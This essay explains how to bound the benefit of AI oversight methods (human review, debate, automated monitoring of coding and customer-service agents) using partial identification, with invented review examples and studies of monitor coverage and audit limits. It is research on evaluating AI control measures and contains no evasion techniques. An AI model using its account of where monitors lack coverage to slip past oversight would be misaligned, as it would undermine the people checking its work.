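# Bounding the benefit of an oversight method under weak and explicit assumptions

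## What is being measured, and why a range

An oversight method is a procedure meant to catch, correct or prevent bad behaviour by an AI system. In human review, a staff member checks what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps, using software tools) has done or proposes to do. In debate, AI models argue for and against an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In automated monitoring, a separate program follows the agent's activity. OpenAI runs such a monitor on its own coding agents. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, and sends people only the interactions that look problematic, as IT Brief UK reported.

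Oversight methods take time and money, so people will want to know how much they help. Measuring this means comparing the outcome with the method to what the outcome would have been without it, and nobody can observe both for the same task. This is why the evidence often supports a range of values rather than a single number.

### Two outcomes for every task

Statisticians write the comparison in terms of potential outcomes, the two results a task would have with the method and without it. Score a task 1 if it ends without a serious fault and 0 otherwise. Y(1) is the score the task would get with oversight and Y(0) the score it would get without. For one task, Y(1) − Y(0) can be +1 (oversight rescued it), 0 (oversight made no difference) or −1 (oversight spoiled it, perhaps because a reviewer replaced a correct action with a wrong one). The benefit is the average over a named set of tasks:

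benefit = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The benefit, in percentage points, equals the share of tasks the method rescues minus the share it spoils. A benefit of 5 points could come from rescuing 5% of tasks and spoiling none, or from rescuing 25% and spoiling 20%.

We can observe only one of the two scores. We can rerun some tasks in a simulator, but the agent may take a different path the next time, and we can't rerun an interaction with a live customer.

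### Outcome, tasks, comparator, unit

The claim "review adds 5 points" has no definite meaning until the effect is defined. Under ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on the statistics of drug trials, planners define the effect by its population, treatment, outcome, summary figure and handling of events that disrupt the treatment. Oversight studies need to specify much the same things. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) points out that the guideline's definition already relies on potential outcomes, because it compares the same patients under different treatments.

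The outcome might be a serious fault, any broken rule, or a failure to finish the job, and a method can reduce one while increasing another. The benefit also depends on the tasks. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents, and warns that evaluators may not make clear which they are estimating. The comparator, the alternative against which the benefit is measured, might be no review at all, accepting the model's answer, or a check that uses fewer resources. The choice of comparator can change the conclusion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports gains from debate over a consultancy baseline, in which only one model advises the judge, but a single independent critique achieved most of the same gains.

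The unit is easier to overlook. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, studied a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, a virtual coin flip determined whether a reviewer model checked the call or the call went straight through. The same runs support three different answers to "what does reviewing a cancellation add?":

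- the effect of reviewing this one cancellation while coin flips continue to settle the later calls;
- the effect of reviewing this one cancellation when no later call gets a review;
- the effect of a policy of reviewing every cancellation, against a policy of never reviewing anything.

The effects on single calls do not generally add up to the effect of the policy, because each review changes what the agent does next and therefore which calls it makes later. The effect also varies by type of call. For an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sawarni and colleagues estimated an effect near zero across all calls that read data, but a positive effect for calls that look up account details.

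*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template that a well-scoped claim from a trial of how AI affects people's performance should fit: on these tasks, this assignment changed this outcome by this much, compared with this alternative, over this period. Claims that don't fit usually go beyond the evidence. The template can be applied to oversight with little change.

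### The running example

In an invented example, a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks. Staff choose 4,000 of them (40%) for review before the result goes out. Of the reviewed tasks, 95% end without a serious fault, compared with 90% of the other 6,000, a raw gap of 5 percentage points. The outcome is the absence of a serious fault, the unit is the whole task, and the comparator is no review.

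It is tempting to report those 5 points as the benefit. But staff chose the tasks, and the reviewed ones may have differed from the rest before anyone looked at them. The gap splits exactly into two parts:

raw gap = (benefit on the reviewed tasks) + (head start of the reviewed tasks)

The head start is the difference between how often the reviewed tasks would have ended well without review and how often the unreviewed tasks did. The company knows that the unreviewed tasks ended well 90% of the time. It does not know how often the reviewed tasks would have ended well without review, since it reviewed all of them. The rows below are also invented, and each is fully consistent with the company's records.

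| Reviewed tasks that would have ended well without review | Head start | Benefit on reviewed tasks | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −5 points | +10 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 0 points | +5 points | 5 points |
| 95% | +5 points | 0 points | 5 points |
| 98% | +8 points | −3 points | 5 points |

Review helps more than the gap suggests if staff can spot the risky tasks and pick those, but it may do nothing, or some harm, if they pick short, tidy tasks that are quick to check. The table also covers only the 4,000 reviewed tasks. The benefit over all 10,000 depends on a second unknown, which is what review would have done for the other 6,000. The next section gives the range that remains when one assumes nothing about either unknown.

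In real deployments, overseen tasks may be easier than the rest, which would give oversight a head start. Anthropic's figures for its public API, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show some form of human oversight on 87% of tool calls in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and on 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks also fail more often, a raw comparison would make oversight look more effective than it is. If a company instead sends its riskiest cases to reviewers, the comparison would make oversight look less effective than it is. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, makes the related point that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and that appointing competent people does not settle this.

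### Two sources of doubt

The company's 5-point gap is also subject to sampling error, because another 10,000 tasks would give a slightly different figure. If the tasks are treated as independent draws, the 95% margin is about 1 point either way, so the gap might be anywhere from 4 to 6 points. The margin shrinks with more data, falling to about a tenth of a point for a million tasks with the same percentages.

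A million tasks chosen in the same way would leave the table unchanged, and the company would know no more about how the reviewed tasks would have gone without review. This is a failure of identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) traces the formal distinction between identification and sampling problems to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of everything observable, then asking what remains unknown. Whatever remains is an identification problem, and only better data or further assumptions can reduce it. Manski thinks these problems are often the main difficulty in empirical work. They are easy to miss because a large dataset produces a narrow margin of error around a number that may be wrong.

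With point identification, unlimited data plus the assumptions would fix a single value. If the company's 4,000 tasks had been chosen by coin flip, the head start would be zero apart from chance, and the gap would estimate the benefit. With partial identification, unlimited data plus the assumptions would still leave a range, whose ends are the bounds. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, treat point identification as the special case. Researchers who insist on it look for assumptions that give an exact value, while those who use partial identification start from assumptions they find plausible and work out what follows.

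Bounds can be correct and still wider than necessary. Suppose the company is willing to assume only that between 85% and 95% of its reviewed tasks would have ended well without review. The benefit on those tasks then lies between 0 and 10 points. Reporting "between −5 and 20" would be correct but needlessly imprecise. The bounds 0 and 10 are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. Sharpness is always relative to the stated assumptions, as Kline and Tamer stress, and researchers typically believe more than they write down. Kline and Tamer advise against choosing assumptions just to get a sharp result.

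### What an assumption costs

The company could narrow its range by making stronger assumptions. If the figure without review lay between 85% and 90%, the benefit on reviewed tasks would be 5 to 10 points. If it were exactly 90%, the benefit would be 5 points. The data don't change, so the added precision comes entirely from the assumptions.

Manski calls this trade the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. The law is close to a truism when one assumption falls inside another, as "exactly 90%" falls inside "between 85% and 90%", because the narrower claim cannot be more probable than the wider one. The law does not rank assumptions of different kinds, such as "staff pick riskier tasks" and "review never makes anything worse". It also does not measure credibility, which Manski regards as subjective and perhaps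 impossible to define in any deep way.

A study of juvenile courts shows that the choice of assumption can reverse the conclusion. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, describes work he did with Daniel Nagin on whether young offenders in Utah reoffended less after judges sent them to residential confinement or to treatment outside it. With no assumption about how judges chose, the data supported only weak conclusions. The data suggested that confinement increased reoffending if judges were assumed to choose whichever sentence minimised it, but that confinement reduced reoffending if judges were assumed to confine the higher-risk offenders. Staff who pick tasks for review are in the judges' position, and a company that has never asked how they pick has little basis for preferring either assumption.

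### Incredible certitude

Researchers and officials often report one number instead of a range. Manski calls this habit incredible certitude, which means reporting exact findings that rest on assumptions too weakly supported to justify the exactness. Manski lists six practices that contribute to it, mostly with cases from American public policy, and each has a counterpart in oversight.

*Conventional certitude* is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. Manski's main example is the official scoring of bills in Congress. In 2010, a forecast that a bill would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years was published with no margin of error, and newspapers largely repeated it as fact. The belief that a human in the loop makes a system safe is widely accepted in a similar way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard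 every legal regime relies on, yet describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number.

*Dueling certitudes* are contradictory predictions from different assumptions, each stated as exact. A former director of the same budget office responded to its forecast with his own, which predicted a $562 billion increase in deficits. Two analysts at the invented company could also contradict each other without either making an arithmetic mistake. One assumes staff choose tasks as if at random and reports 5 points; the other assumes the 85% row of the table and reports 10 points for the reviewed tasks.

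The analyst who reports 10 is *conflating science and advocacy* if they work for the firm that sells the review software and looked for an assumption that would produce a large figure. A subtler form shifts the burden of proof. Manski finds it in Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers, which treated vouchers as the better policy unless someone showed otherwise. An argument that presumes a monitor works until someone proves it doesn't has the same structure.

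*Wishful extrapolation* means applying a finding to a new setting on the untenable assumption that nothing relevant has changed. Drug regulators do something like this when they assume that patients at large will respond as trial volunteers did. The title finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests a hypothetical example in oversight. A company that measured the benefit of debate with human judges, then replaced them with a weaker AI model to save money, would have no grounds for expecting the same benefit.

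*Illogical certitude* comes from faulty deduction, most commonly from treating a failure to reject a hypothesis as proof of it. In another experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, on an agent operating a simulated phone, reviewing tool calls involving time and calculations raised the task score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. The interval includes both zero and a gain of 3 points, so the result does not show that review is useless there. For one tool in the group, which builds timestamps, the estimate was 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. That does not prove the timestamp effect either, because the experiment covered 49 overlapping groups and the intervals are not adjusted for so many comparisons.

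*Media overreach* is premature or exaggerated reporting. In the running example, serious faults occur in 10% of unreviewed tasks and 5% of reviewed ones, so a newspaper might run the headline "Human review halves AI failures." That headline is consistent with only one row of the table, the one with no head start.

People report a single number instead of a range partly because audiences want one. When Manski presented early results on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

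Researchers can also avoid the uncertainty in a more defensible way, by answering a different question. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, complains that researchers who cannot credibly determine the effect that matters for policy often switch to one they can determine, giving up relevance for certainty. An oversight team does this when it reports how often its reviewers spot faults planted in a test set. That rate may be exact and useful, but it does not measure the benefit of review on the company's tasks.

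### The case for picking the simplest theory

Not everyone agrees that a scientist should stop at a range. A long tradition holds that when several theories fit the data equally well, one should choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Friedman wrote in 1953 that the choice among such theories must be partly arbitrary, but that simplicity and fruitfulness are sensible guides. The philosopher Richard Swinburne went further and argued that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true. Occam's razor also has strong support in AI research; Marcus Hutter and colleagues called it the most important philosophical tool for science. In the running example, Occam's razor would presumably favour the hypothesis that reviewed and unreviewed tasks are alike, which implies a benefit of 5 points.

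Manski replies that nobody has given "simplicity" a clear general meaning, and that he knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more often true. Simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. His main objection is that people want to know a policy's effect in order to choose well, and advocates of the razor have not shown that settling on one theory leads to better choices. He notes that Friedman never considered that a scientist might report predictions under every plausible theory that fits.

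Some defences of simplicity, such as Tom Sterkenburg's from 2025, don't assume that the true hypothesis is simple. Sterkenburg uses statistical learning theory to justify a preference for simplicity as a means to an end. Manski accepts that simplicity can be well defined and relevant for algorithms that differ in computational complexity. But this kind of learning theory concerns how well a rule fitted to a sample will predict further cases from the same source. The company's source never produces the cases it needs, which are reviewed tasks as they would have gone without review. A rule could therefore predict every future record correctly without ruling out any of the four rows of the table.

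A more practical defence of a single number is that it saves effort and helps a group coordinate. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, concedes that this may have some appeal in limited contexts, but adds that decisions can get worse when the certainty behind the number is not credible. The company might save an afternoon by agreeing on 5 points, then pay for years for a review that, if the third row of the table is correct, does nothing for the tasks it covers. The company does not need to agree on one row before it acts, because some criteria for choosing under uncertainty take the whole range into account.

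## Bounds that use the data alone

The company can calculate a range for the benefit without guessing how its reviewed tasks would have gone without review, or how its unreviewed tasks would have gone with it. Both unknowns are shares of tasks, so each must be between 0% and 100%. The method comes from Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), and economists call the results worst-case bounds.

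### The derivation

The benefit over all 10,000 tasks is the share that would end well if staff reviewed everything minus the share that would end well if they reviewed nothing. The company has observed only part of each share. It can separate the observed part from the unobserved part using the law of total probability: an overall rate is the average of the subgroup rates, weighted by subgroup size.

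If staff reviewed every task, the rate would be

(40% × 95%) + (60% × the rate at which the unreviewed tasks would end well with review)

The first product is 38%. The company's records contain no information about the unknown rate in the second product. Setting that rate to 0 gives an overall rate of 38%, and setting it to 1 gives 98%.

If staff reviewed nothing, the rate would be

(60% × 90%) + (40% × the rate at which the reviewed tasks would end well without review)

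Here the first product is 54%, and the same replacement gives a range of 54% to 94%.

The benefit is lowest if the rate with review is at its low end and the rate without review is at its high end, which gives 38 − 94 = −56 points. The highest possible benefit is 98 − 54 = +44 points. For the 4,000 reviewed tasks alone, only the rate without review is unknown, and the benefit is between −5 and +95 points.

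Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, gives the calculation for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, such as a quality score between 0 and 1. When an outcome has no maximum, such as the money a fault costs, the average benefit has no bounds, because a few unseen disasters could change the average by any amount. Manski shows that the median can still have bounds. At least 54% of the company's tasks would end well without review, so if a task that ends well costs nothing, the median cost without review is exactly zero. However, the median is little help to a company worried about rare and expensive faults.

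Even these bounds need some assumptions. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) lists consistency, which means that the recorded result of a reviewed task is the result that task has under review. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, adds that a task's result must not depend on whether other tasks are reviewed. This second assumption could easily fail in practice. If reviewers' corrections go into the agent's instructions for later tasks, the "unreviewed" tasks have already benefited from review, and their 90% is not the rate the company would see if it reviewed nothing.

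### Why the width is always 100 points

Counting task by task gives the same range. The company knows only one of each task's two scores. The missing score is either 0 or 1, so the effect of review on that task has two possible values.

| Record (invented) | Tasks | Possible effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, ended well | 3,800 | 0 or +1 |
| Reviewed, serious fault | 200 | −1 or 0 |
| Not reviewed, ended well | 5,400 | −1 or 0 |
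| Not reviewed, serious fault | 600 | 0 or +1 |

If every effect takes its higher value, review rescues 3,800 + 600 = 4,400 tasks and spoils none, a benefit of 44 points. If every effect takes its lower value, review spoils 200 + 5,400 = 5,600 tasks and rescues none, a benefit of −56 points.

In every row of the table, the two possible values are 1 apart, so the highest possible average exceeds the lowest by exactly 1, or 100 points. One of the two values in each row is 0, so a benefit of zero is always possible. Neither result depends on the numbers of tasks, so both hold for any data on a binary outcome.

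In symbols, let p be the share of tasks that staff review, a the rate of good outcomes among those tasks, and b the rate among the rest. Then

lowest benefit = pa − (1 − p)b − p

highest benefit = pa − (1 − p)b + (1 − p)

and the difference between them is p + (1 − p) = 1.

The width therefore doesn't depend on how much the company reviews. If staff reviewed all 10,000 tasks and 95% ended well, the company would know the exact rate with review but nothing about the rate without it. The range would be −5 to +95 points, which is still 100 points wide.

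The range can be wider than 100 points if both scores are missing for some tasks. Suppose staff had sent 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks to an AI reviewer instead. Those tasks would have neither a human-review score nor a no-review score, so the effect of human review on each could be anything from −1 to +1, and the width would grow to 110 points. Molinari gives the general formula, under which the width for a binary outcome is between 100 and 200 points.

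### No better analysis of the same records

The bounds are sharp, which Molinari proves by noting that the data place no restriction on the unseen outcomes. The data are consistent with all of those outcomes being at the floor, with all of them being at the ceiling, and with mixtures that produce every value in between. The data are also consistent with reviewed and unreviewed tasks being alike, so the raw gap of 5 points always lies within the bounds. Manski concludes that no data of this kind can disprove a researcher's belief that people were assigned to treatments as if at random.

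*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) demonstrates the problem for AI agents with 272 pairs of simulated worlds. In each pair, an update to an agent was safe in one world and harmful in the other, but the records available to an auditor before deployment were identical byte for byte. When Behera and Payal ran nine decision rules on these records with the same random draws, every rule necessarily made the same decisions in both worlds of a pair. A rule that abstains 20% of the time must therefore make the wrong decision at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. Behera and Payal constructed the pairs to match, so the experiment does not show how often real audits face this problem.

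### What the range rules out

Before the company looks at any data, the benefit could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. The records halve that range. They rule out a benefit of 50 points, for example, so a vendor who promised that much for these tasks would be wrong, whatever the staff's reasons for choosing tasks.

The ranges for the two separate rates can be more useful than the range for the benefit. If staff reviewed every task, at most 98% would end well, because 200 of the tasks they did review still ended in a serious fault. If the company has promised customers a fault rate below 1%, it cannot keep that promise by extending the present kind of review to every task. This conclusion requires no assumption about how staff pick tasks.

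The ceiling on the benefit is low when faults are rare and staff review few tasks. In another invented case, they review 1% of tasks, and 99.5% of tasks end well in both groups. The highest possible benefit is then about 1.5 points, because review can't improve tasks that went well without it, which are nearly all of them. If reviewing every task would cost more than a gain of 1.5 points is worth, the company can reject the plan on the data alone. The floor, at about −98.5 points, is too low to justify accepting it.

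### The objection that the range is useless

Statisticians knew about this kind of calculation long before 1990 but mostly chose not to use it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. The textbook describes bounds on treatment effects as often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. Manski attributes part of the neglect to a mistaken inference. Researchers knew that nothing can be learned about the average of an unbounded outcome when some values are missing, and they wrongly concluded that nothing can be learned about any other quantity either.

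Real data can be as unhelpful as the invented example. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, works through Manski and Nagin's study of 13,197 young offenders in Utah's juvenile courts. Courts sent 11% of them to residential treatment. Of those, 77% reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. The raw gap is 18 points, more than three times the gap in the running example, but the worst-case range for the effect on reoffending is −56 to +44 points. The running example has the same range by coincidence, but here a positive number means more reoffending. Splitting the offenders by their history didn't narrow the range. It was −48 to +52 points for those with no earlier referral to the courts, and −65 to +35 for those with one.

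Kline and Tamer reply that a researcher still learns more from a wide range than from refusing to analyse the data because no exact answer is available. This is true, but it is a modest claim. Few companies would pay for an analysis that only narrows the answer to between −56 and +44, and the critics are right that nobody could decide from that range alone whether review does more good than harm.

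Molinari offers a better defence of the worst-case range. It shows that the data alone don't settle whether the effect is positive or negative, so anyone who asserts that review helps must be relying on an assumption, and others can ask which one. Molinari recommends starting from this range and reporting how much each added assumption shrinks it. The company could then see, for instance, how much of its final answer came from the records and how much from a belief about whether staff pick the riskier tasks (the subject of "Assumptions about direction").

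### Outcomes that nobody checked

So far the company has known how every task ended. Often nobody has looked. Suppose, in a new invented example, that a monitor reads 80% of an agent's sessions and that people confirm a fault in 1% of the sessions it reads. Assume for now that the checks are accurate, since "Outcomes scored by fallible judges" deals with errors in them. The overall fault rate is

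(80% × 1%) + (20% × the fault rate in unread sessions)

Setting the unknown rate to 0 and then to 1 gives a lower bound of 0.8% and an upper bound of 20.8%. The gap between them is the share of sessions that nobody read, so it would stay at 20 points even if the same monitor ran on ten times as many sessions. To bring the upper bound down to 2%, with faults still at 1% of read sessions, the monitor would have to read about 99% of them. Anyone who relies on a monitor's fault count should therefore ask what share of sessions it covered. In a risk assessment of one of its models, Anthropic lists better coverage of internal monitoring among the improvements it hopes to make.

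The same arithmetic applied to infection rates at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) derives the worst-case range for the infection rate from the share of people tested and the share of tests that came back positive. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) calculates the range for Illinois, New York and Italy, where health services had tested about 0.5%, 1.7% and 1.2% of people by 6 April 2020. With no assumption about untested people, the range was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places. Manski and Molinari concluded that researchers could learn almost nothing from the test results alone about how many people had caught the virus, and that only a huge increase in testing would narrow the range much.

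Unchecked outcomes also widen the range for the benefit. In the running example, suppose the company learned how only half of its 6,000 unreviewed tasks ended, and that 90% of those ended well. For the other 3,000, it has neither the score with review nor the score without it. The range grows from 100 points wide to 130, and runs from −59 to +71.

### When oversight also produces the record

An oversight method often stops or corrects faults and also records the faults it finds. A company that increases oversight may therefore record more faults while its agents' results improve.

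In January, a hypothetical company's agents run 1,000 sessions, 100 of which contain a fault. The company has no monitor and records only the 20 faults that customers complain about, so its recorded fault rate is 2%. In February, the agents run another 1,000 sessions with a monitor that prevents 40 of the 100 faults that would otherwise have occurred and logs the other 60. The true fault rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the recorded rate rises from 2% to 6%, so a manager who trusts the record would wrongly conclude that the monitor did harm.

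Worst-case bounds avoid this mistake by treating January's other 980 sessions as unchecked instead of fault-free. January's fault rate then lies between 2% and 100%. If the two months were otherwise alike and the monitor missed nothing in February, the benefit lies between −4 and +94 points. The manager's reading, −4, is the lowest value in that range and is correct only if customers complained about every fault in January.

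Ratios computed from such a record can also mislead. In March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases had died. Manski and Molinari point out that, if deaths were recorded accurately, this figure was only an upper bound on the death rate among infected people, because many infections went unreported. For the same reason, if a monitor tends to miss minor faults, the share of recorded faults that are serious will overstate the true share.

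The problem is larger when a record draws on several sources. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues 487 incidents involving AI agents. Of the 202 records of failures in ordinary use or other safety failures, 179 describe an outcome that actually occurred. Of the 285 from research demonstrations and responsible disclosures (reports of a weakness by the people who found it), only 5 describe one. The overall share with an actual outcome, 38%, therefore depends heavily on who was looking for incidents and why. More research demonstrations would lower it even if agents behaved as before.

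A company can reduce the problem by having people outside the review team score finished tasks from both groups by the same rules. They can score a random sample instead of every task, as "Random assignment and instruments" explains. Using the same automatic detector on both groups would also apply the same rules to each, but the results might not be meaningful. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited detectors of agent behaviour on artificial arithmetic and chemistry tasks and found that a detector's output could be correct under its own rules and still misdescribe what the agent had done.

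Behera and Payal tested how far fresh outcomes help by giving a monitor new data on harm, collected after the update to the agent was final. With a limit of 20,000 attempted observations per simulated deployment, the monitor reached the right decision in at least 16 of 20 runs for each of the 544 worlds that were indistinguishable from the earlier records alone. In a separate test with the same limit, it reliably separated safe from harmful in only four of 18 harder and easier settings. It stayed undecided for longer when the affected group was rare, when the harm rate was close to the permitted threshold, and when outcomes were missing. The monitor also relies on the assumption that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm, which is false if the company's only outcomes are the faults its overseers caught.

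## Assumptions about direction

From its records alone, the company can conclude only that the benefit lies between −56 and +44 points. To narrow that range, it must assume something about how review works or how staff choose tasks. It could assume, for example, that review never makes a task worse, or that staff tend to pick the riskier tasks. These assumptions give the direction of an effect but not its size, so they are easier to defend than the claim that staff choose tasks as if at random.

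### "Review never hurts"

Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, worked out what follows if a treatment can move outcomes in only one direction, without assuming anything about who gets the treatment. For oversight, monotone response is the assumption that the method never makes a task's outcome worse, so Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every task.

Assuming that review never hurts narrows the range for the company's tasks. Staff reviewed 200 tasks that ended in a serious fault. With no assumptions, review might have caused those faults. If review never hurts, those tasks would have failed anyway, so review had no effect on them. Similarly, the 5,400 unreviewed tasks that ended well would also have ended well with review, so the effect on them is also zero. Review may still have prevented faults in the 3,800 reviewed tasks that ended well, and it might have prevented the faults in the 600 unreviewed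 tasks that failed. The benefit is therefore between 0 and 44 percentage points.

Assuming that review never hurts raises the lower bound on its benefit to zero. The upper bound doesn't change, because the assumption rules out only harm. No data could raise the lower bound further under this assumption alone. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) shows why in a proof about schools, where the data and the assumption are always consistent with a treatment that has no effect on anyone. A company that makes this assumption and then reports a benefit of "at least zero" is therefore only restating the assumption.

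The assumption is more useful for the two separate rates, because every record now helps to bound both of them, as Molinari points out. Of the 10,000 tasks, 92% ended well. If review never hurts, reviewing every task would give a rate of at least 92%, compared with the worst-case floor of 38%, and reviewing nothing would give at most 92%. The assumption also bounds the results of a method that nobody has tried. If the company had never reviewed anything and 90% of its tasks ended well, it could conclude that at least 90% would end well with review.

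### "Staff pick the riskier tasks"

Manski and John Pepper introduced monotone selection in 2000. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper (2008) explain it as a weaker form of a very common assumption, that the treated and untreated groups would have the same average outcome if both got the same treatment. Monotone selection assumes only that the treated group's average would be at least as high as the untreated group's, or only that it would be at most as high.

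If staff pick the riskier tasks, two things follow:

- Without review, the reviewed tasks would have ended well at most as often as the unreviewed tasks did, which is 90%.
- With review, the unreviewed tasks would end well at least as often as the reviewed tasks did, which is 95%.

The company can put these limits into the calculation from the previous section. If staff reviewed every task, the rate would be

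(40% × 95%) + (60% × a rate between 95% and 100%) = 95% to 98%

If they reviewed nothing, it would be

(60% × 90%) + (40% × a rate between 0% and 90%) = 54% to 90%

The lowest possible benefit is now the raw gap, a − b in the symbols of the previous section, which is 95 − 90 = 5 points. The highest is 98 − 54 = 44 points. The raw gap understates the benefit of review because the reviewed tasks started behind and still finished ahead.

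This floor depends on the data, unlike the floor of zero under monotone response. If the reviewed tasks had ended well 3 points less often than the others, the floor would be −3. In the running example the floor is positive, so the company can conclude that review helps on average without assuming that it never hurts.

The assumption about how unreviewed tasks would do with review is easy to overlook. Without it, the company can still say that the benefit for the 4,000 reviewed tasks is at least 5 points, as long as at most 90% of them would have ended well without review. But the company needs the assumption for the other 6,000 tasks, and it could be wrong. Suppose the reviewers are experts in payment systems, so they pick risky payment tasks and fix most of the faults. They might add nothing to a legal task, or make it worse. If the company drops this part of the assumption, the range for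 all 10,000 tasks is −52 to +44 points, hardly narrower than the worst-case range.

### "Staff pick the safer tasks"

If staff instead pick the safer tasks for review, the inequalities are reversed. The reviewed tasks would have ended well at least 90% of the time without review, and the unreviewed tasks would have ended well at most 95% of the time with it. The benefit is then between −56 and +5 points, so the raw gap is an upper bound. If review also never makes an outcome worse, the benefit is between 0 and 5 points.

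| Assumption (invented example) | Lowest benefit | Highest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | −56 | +44 |
| Review never hurts | 0 | +44 |
| Staff pick riskier tasks | +5 (the raw gap) | +44 |
| Staff pick riskier tasks, and review never hurts | +5 (the raw gap) | +44 |
| Staff pick safer tasks | −56 | +5 (the raw gap) |
| Staff pick safer tasks, and review never hurts | 0 | +5 (the raw gap) |

The records are the same in every row, so whether 5 points is the least or the most that review could add depends entirely on how staff choose. Only a benefit of exactly 5 points is consistent with both assumptions, and this is also the benefit for a company whose staff choose as if at random.

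The data can contradict the assumptions in the last row. If staff pick safer tasks and review never hurts, the reviewed tasks must do at least as well as the rest. A negative raw gap would therefore prove that at least one assumption is false, but a positive gap wouldn't prove that either is true.

Manski and Pepper show that the same two assumptions also give a range when the outcome has no maximum. In another invented case, faults cost the company an average of $40 per unreviewed task and $25 per reviewed task. Worst-case bounds put no limit on the average saving here. If staff pick the cheaper, safer tasks for review and review never raises any task's cost, the average saving is between $0 and $15 per task.

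Manski and Pepper warn against confusing monotone response with monotone selection, since people may describe both in the same words. "Reviewed tasks do better" could mean that reviewing a given task would improve its outcome, or that staff tend to review tasks that would do better anyway. A manager may believe one of these and accidentally use the formula for the other.

The two assumptions together can still give a wide range. Manski and Pepper first applied them to the effect of schooling on wages. They assumed that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage, and that people who choose more schooling would earn more on average at any given level of schooling. Okumura and Usui, in *Concave-Monotone Treatment Response and Monotone Treatment Selection*, remark that the resulting bounds were wide enough to contain almost every published estimate. They added the assumption of diminishing returns,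 that each extra year of schooling raises wages by no more than the year before. Their upper bounds were between 7% and 57% of those from Manski and Pepper's method. A company that varies the length of its reviews could assume diminishing returns to reviewers' time. The assumption doesn't help if each task gets either a standard review or none, because there is no second increase in review time to compare with the first.

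### Finding out how staff choose

The company can look for evidence about the direction of selection. Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016) faced a similar question in *Going beyond LATE*, a study of job training, where they had to decide which groups would have better average outcomes. They propose comparing the groups on characteristics that were recorded beforehand and probably predict the outcome.

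For agent tasks, such characteristics might include the length of the instructions, the number of tools the agent could use, and the past fault rate for that type of task. If the reviewed tasks belong to types that failed 14% of the time last year, and the unreviewed tasks to types that failed 8% of the time, the company has some reason to think its staff pick riskier tasks to review. The comparison isn't conclusive, because staff may also react to something the records omit, such as a customer's tone. Asking staff how they choose, or giving them a written rule, would help. If the direction is still doubtful, the company can ask how large a departure from the assumption would change its conclusion (see "How far an assumption can fail").

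### Testing "never hurts"

Monotone response assumes that a method never makes any task's outcome worse, so an average loss in a fair comparison refutes it. The size of the loss is also a lower bound on the share of tasks the method spoiled, because the benefit is the share rescued minus the share spoiled. If review lowers the rate of good outcomes by 6 points, it must have spoiled at least 6% of tasks. An average gain does not establish monotone response, because the method could have spoiled many tasks while rescuing more.

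Any such refutation applies to only one comparator. Review could be better than people working alone and still be worse than accepting the model's answer without review.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found this pattern in the first of two preregistered studies, for which they published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. The researchers already had the model's answer to every question and chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four. They told participants that the model was usually, but not always, right.

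Participants first answered alone, and 55% of their answers were correct. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in an open conversation and answered again. Half of them began by reading arguments the model had written for both answers, a very simple form of debate.

| Way of answering | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55% |
| After talking to the model, without the arguments | 69% |
| After talking to the model, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
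| Accepting the model's recorded answer | 75% |

The group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model's 75% (p = 0.003; chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 1,000). The difference between 73% and 75% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Participants overall scored 71%, significantly below the model (p = 0.007). Recchia and colleagues had predicted that people working with the model would beat it.

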